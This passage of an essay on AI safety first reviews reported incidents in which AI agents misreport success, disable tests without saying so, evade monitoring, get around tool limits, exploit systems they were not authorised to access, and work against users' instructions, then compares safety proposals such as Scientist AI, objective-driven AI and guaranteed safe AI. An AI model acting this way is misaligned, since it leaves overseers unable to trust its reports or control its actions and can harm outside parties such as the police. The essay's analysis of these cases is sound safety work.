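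Similar cases occur in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and a similar share contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. One agent that was updating a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary reported that it had converted the tests, so ignorance doesn't explain the false report. Carelessness might, but it is a poor explanation for other sessions, in which agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then did so without saying so.

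Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models had tools that could reach the live internet. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that a site had restricted, and got around the limits of their web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

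Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, in the form case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police an invented witness report. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that models also filed visa forms during tests.

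Nothing about the tip suggests that the model had a goal concerning the police. Its assignment was vague and no rule barred it from using the form on the page, so incomplete instructions explain much of what happened. But the model chose the example task, made up the evidence and decided to continue. These were the controller's decisions, and the form carried them out as a solver would.

The cases in which Claude got around restrictions are harder to attribute to missing instructions, because a limit was already in place. They are also direct evidence against relying on one narrow tool, since limits on the fetching tool failed when the model could use other services to do the same job. The models seem to have given too little weight to the limits while pursuing their assigned work. This is different from pursuing a private aim, though it can cause the same harm.

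Two more serious sets of findings from Anthropic are a better test of the difference between goals and mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models might have believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise.

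In September, Anthropic edited a transcript from these incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief about the setting can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic nevertheless found that the models had never departed from the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden evidence. Most plausibly, the models gave too much weight to completing the exercise, which is a fault in their priorities even though people had assigned the goal.

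Models can also act on aims that nobody assigned, at least in simulations. Anthropic has described case studies in which a model worked against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. In such a case, people would learn little from the user's written request about the goal behind the model's use of its tools.

Tests may give a distorted picture of how often any of this happens. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six behaved worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its behavior, and misinforming it about what was measured made its behavior worse. Some behavior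 that seems to reveal a bad goal may therefore come from a wrong guess about what the test is for. Researchers would need to correct that guess and rerun the test to tell the two apart.

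## Safety proposals built on a separate, explicit planner

Several AI safety proposals try to take the choice of goal, as well as the search, out of the learned network and put it where people can read it. They divide the work in different ways:

| Proposal | What is learned | Where search runs | Who writes the objective | Does training feed search results back into the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
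| Optimization layers | The numbers that define a problem | A conventional solver among the network's layers | People choose its form, and training sets the numbers | Only as an error signal, because the solver always runs |
| Objective-driven AI | World model and critic | A planner that minimizes predicted cost | People write the basic cost | Yes, if a policy network learns to copy the plans |
| Scientist AI | A network that predicts whether statements are true | Hand-written code around the network | People, in the code and in a definition of harm | Outcomes of its use never act as a reward |
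| Open agency | Models that propose, criticize and carry out plans | Across several models and people | People, in prompts | Left open |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The AI system, and sometimes the world model | Anywhere, including inside the network | People write or audit a safety specification | Left open |

### Optimization layers

In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019), Agrawal, Amos and colleagues put a solver inside a neural network. The solver handles convex problems, where any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, so it can find the best answer reliably.

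Suppose a grid operator needs 10 units of power from two plants. A network reads the weather forecast and outputs two numbers, a and b. A solver then chooses the plants' outputs, x and y, to minimize ax² + by² while keeping x + y = 10. The answer is x = 10b/(a + b), so each plant supplies 5 units when a and b are both 1. From there, a small increase in a lowers x by about 2.5 times that increase. If the first plant should have supplied less, training can use this rate to adjust the network so that it outputs a higher a.

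People can read the solver, the formula and the values of a and b, but they can't tell from the network why it produced those values. If training rewards the operator's profit, a and b may stop reflecting what the power costs to produce. The fixed formula limits the damage, because the solver can only divide 10 units between two plants, whatever a and b are. But the method only works for problems that people can write as equations, and the layers before the solver could still learn to search.

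### Objective-driven AI

In slides on objective-driven AI, Yann LeCun (2023) proposes building a whole agent around explicitly minimizing a cost, or "energy". A learned world model predicts the state that follows each action, and a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost.

The cost combines an intrinsic cost, which people hard-wire and training can't change, with a trainable critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. In LeCun's paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a policy network can also learn to reproduce the planner's actions, so the agent can act quickly without planning. This saves computation, but it pushes the network to absorb the search, as AlphaZero's training does.

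LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that such terms would give the agent reasons to resist human control. Hunger, for example, might be a line of code that reads a robot's battery level. If the world model predicts that people may refuse to recharge the robot, the lowest-cost plan may be to secure a power supply without their permission. That plan is dangerous even though people can read the objective and the search works correctly. Byrnes doubts that deleting these terms would help much, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives it a reason to acquire resources.

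LeCun also suggests terms that would make the agent seek human company and dislike human pain. Nobody knows how to write these as code. Byrnes considers training a network to score video for human joy and pain, then freezing it and making it part of the intrinsic cost. Freezing the network would keep it from getting worse but would also preserve its mistakes. It would have to judge scenes unlike its training examples, and the critic would have to judge plans unlike anything the agent had tried. A planner that searches for low-cost plans will tend to find ones whose cost these networks underestimate, for the same reason that best-of-N sampling finds overrated answers.

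LeCun has argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. This doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, in which a robot seeks control only to recharge. A forum reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's design. The reply concedes that the design isn't provably safe, but says that training from human feedback and other mainstream approaches aren't either.

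*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because errors in memory, evaluation or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants the central network to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this design as Scientist AI. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since published a formal safety argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

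The network, called the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts, such as a measured temperature, from claims. A blogger's opinion, for example, appears only as a record that the blogger wrote it. The Predictor learns to explain why people write what they do, which is meant to keep it from imitating their goals.

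Developers train the Predictor by comparing its answers with this fixed data, and never reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer. They can add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as further facts for the Predictor to explain. Any planning takes place in a hand-written program called the scaffold, which people can audit.

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a set threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a question about making a toxin, where an answer would have a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance without an answer were 1%, the log odds would rise by about 3.7, which would exceed a threshold of, say, 0.5.

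Smaller risks can accumulate. Ten answers that each raised the log odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk from each release doesn't limit the total risk, which developers would have to check separately.

A network that predicts people this well may contain search, because people plan. The proposal allows for this because it distinguishes predicting an agent from being one. The danger is a Predictor that chooses its answers to bring about some outcome.

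Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a network. To cause serious harm despite the scaffold's checks, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers in a coordinated way. They group all possible Predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

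The disagreement is over whether R and C are small. The paper illustrates R with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 replies to each of them. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000. The paper doesn't rely on independence, and neural networks often repeat the same error, as KataGo did when it misjudged rings of stones in position after position. A single flaw, such as a learned optimizer, could cause all 10,000 errors. If that flaw had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 errors would also be 1%.

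The argument for a small C is that training doesn't favor dangerous Predictors if it never rewards outcomes. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, but training could still favor a learned optimizer because it predicts well, whatever it does later. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer would either be visible in the system's written explanations or make coordinated errors about harm, which training would penalize if it included enough questions about harm. They also accept that the explanations may leave out some of what the network has learned, because the network may be unable to put it into words.

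The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no complete algorithm for doing so, and its guarantee doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio argued that the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would work that well in practice or be ready in time to matter.

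The argument about coordinated errors would also be weaker for an agent. If the agent's scaffold searched thousands of plans for one that passed the harm check, it could find plans whose harm the Predictor underestimated. Selecting those plans would have the same effect as coordinated errors, even if the Predictor's errors were accidental.

### AI services and open agencies

Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among many systems. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes general intelligence as a collection of services, such as translation, instead of a single agent.

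Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applies external search to large projects, on the scale of an organization. People give a goal to models that propose several plans. Other models criticize the plans and help people choose one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines.

In the housing association, one model could draft ten schedules, others could estimate the complaints and the number of dead smoke alarms under each one, and a manager could choose. The drafting model could not then pick a schedule that serves a different goal.

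The arrangement doesn't prevent the networks from doing search themselves. Drexler writes that very capable models could fill any of the roles, and a commenter asked how the proposal deals with learned optimizers. Another commenter suggested sending each question to 10 to 20 models and rejecting plans that differ too much from the rest, which would multiply the hardware cost by about 10 to 20. This would catch a fault in one model, but models trained on similar data may share a fault.

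Drexler's defense against secret plans is that one system must write out its plan before another can carry it out, and people can reject poorly explained plans. However, people would see only the plan, not the model's reasons for proposing it. A commenter on the post *The Open Agency Model* also warned that a system of well-behaved parts can drift towards bad outcomes and resist changes to its goals, as corporations sometimes do.

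*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay from late 2025, argues that current AI systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. That is broadly true of coding agents, but a system that waits for instructions can still carry them out in a way nobody wanted. For example, some coding agents have disabled tests without telling the user.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, focus on checking what an AI system does, however it was built. Unlike Dalrymple's earlier idea of engineered optimizers, this proposal lets the AI search internally and remain unreadable, but its output has to pass a check with three parts:

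- **A world model** describes how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This should be easier than interpreting the network, partly because the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

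A safety specification must also be one the system can satisfy completely, unlike the second controller's open-ended goal. An example is "at most 300 complaints a week, and no smoke alarm dead for more than seven days". Once the system meets this specification, more optimization can't satisfy it any further.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that a 100-step plan meets the specification guarantees only about a 90% chance that it will do so in reality. For 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 37%.

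People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an accurate model of human behavior would amount to a general AI, so it could bring back the problem of hidden search. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but if the range is wide, every useful plan might fail the requirement.

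They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the verifier can account for uncertainty. Second, every safety method relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI's network, where people can't read it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version that a verifier can analyze.

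Specifications are also hard to write for open-ended tasks. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may work until a strong planner optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI could help find gaps in proposed specifications. Narrow tasks are more promising. For instance, a specification for a DNA synthesizer could forbid it to make certain pathogens.

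### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, describes it as an open agency architecture in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The original plan included training specialized AI systems and demonstrating them in settings such as energy grids and supply chains.

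General-purpose models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that these models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had intended to develop, so it dropped the specialized training. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, moves the £18 million set aside for this work to verification tools in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Ammann also considers a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

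The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Under the revised plan, AI does the difficult search for a proof or certificate, and a small trusted program checks the result.

For example, suppose a heating controller halves the difference between a room's temperature and its target every minute. If the difference is x, x² falls to a quarter of its value each minute. A checker can confirm this with one line of algebra, which proves that the temperature approaches the target from any starting point. The proof holds whether the controller is a simple rule or a network that searches internally, as long as the description of its effect on the room is correct.

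Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proof work. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases before they rely on a proof.
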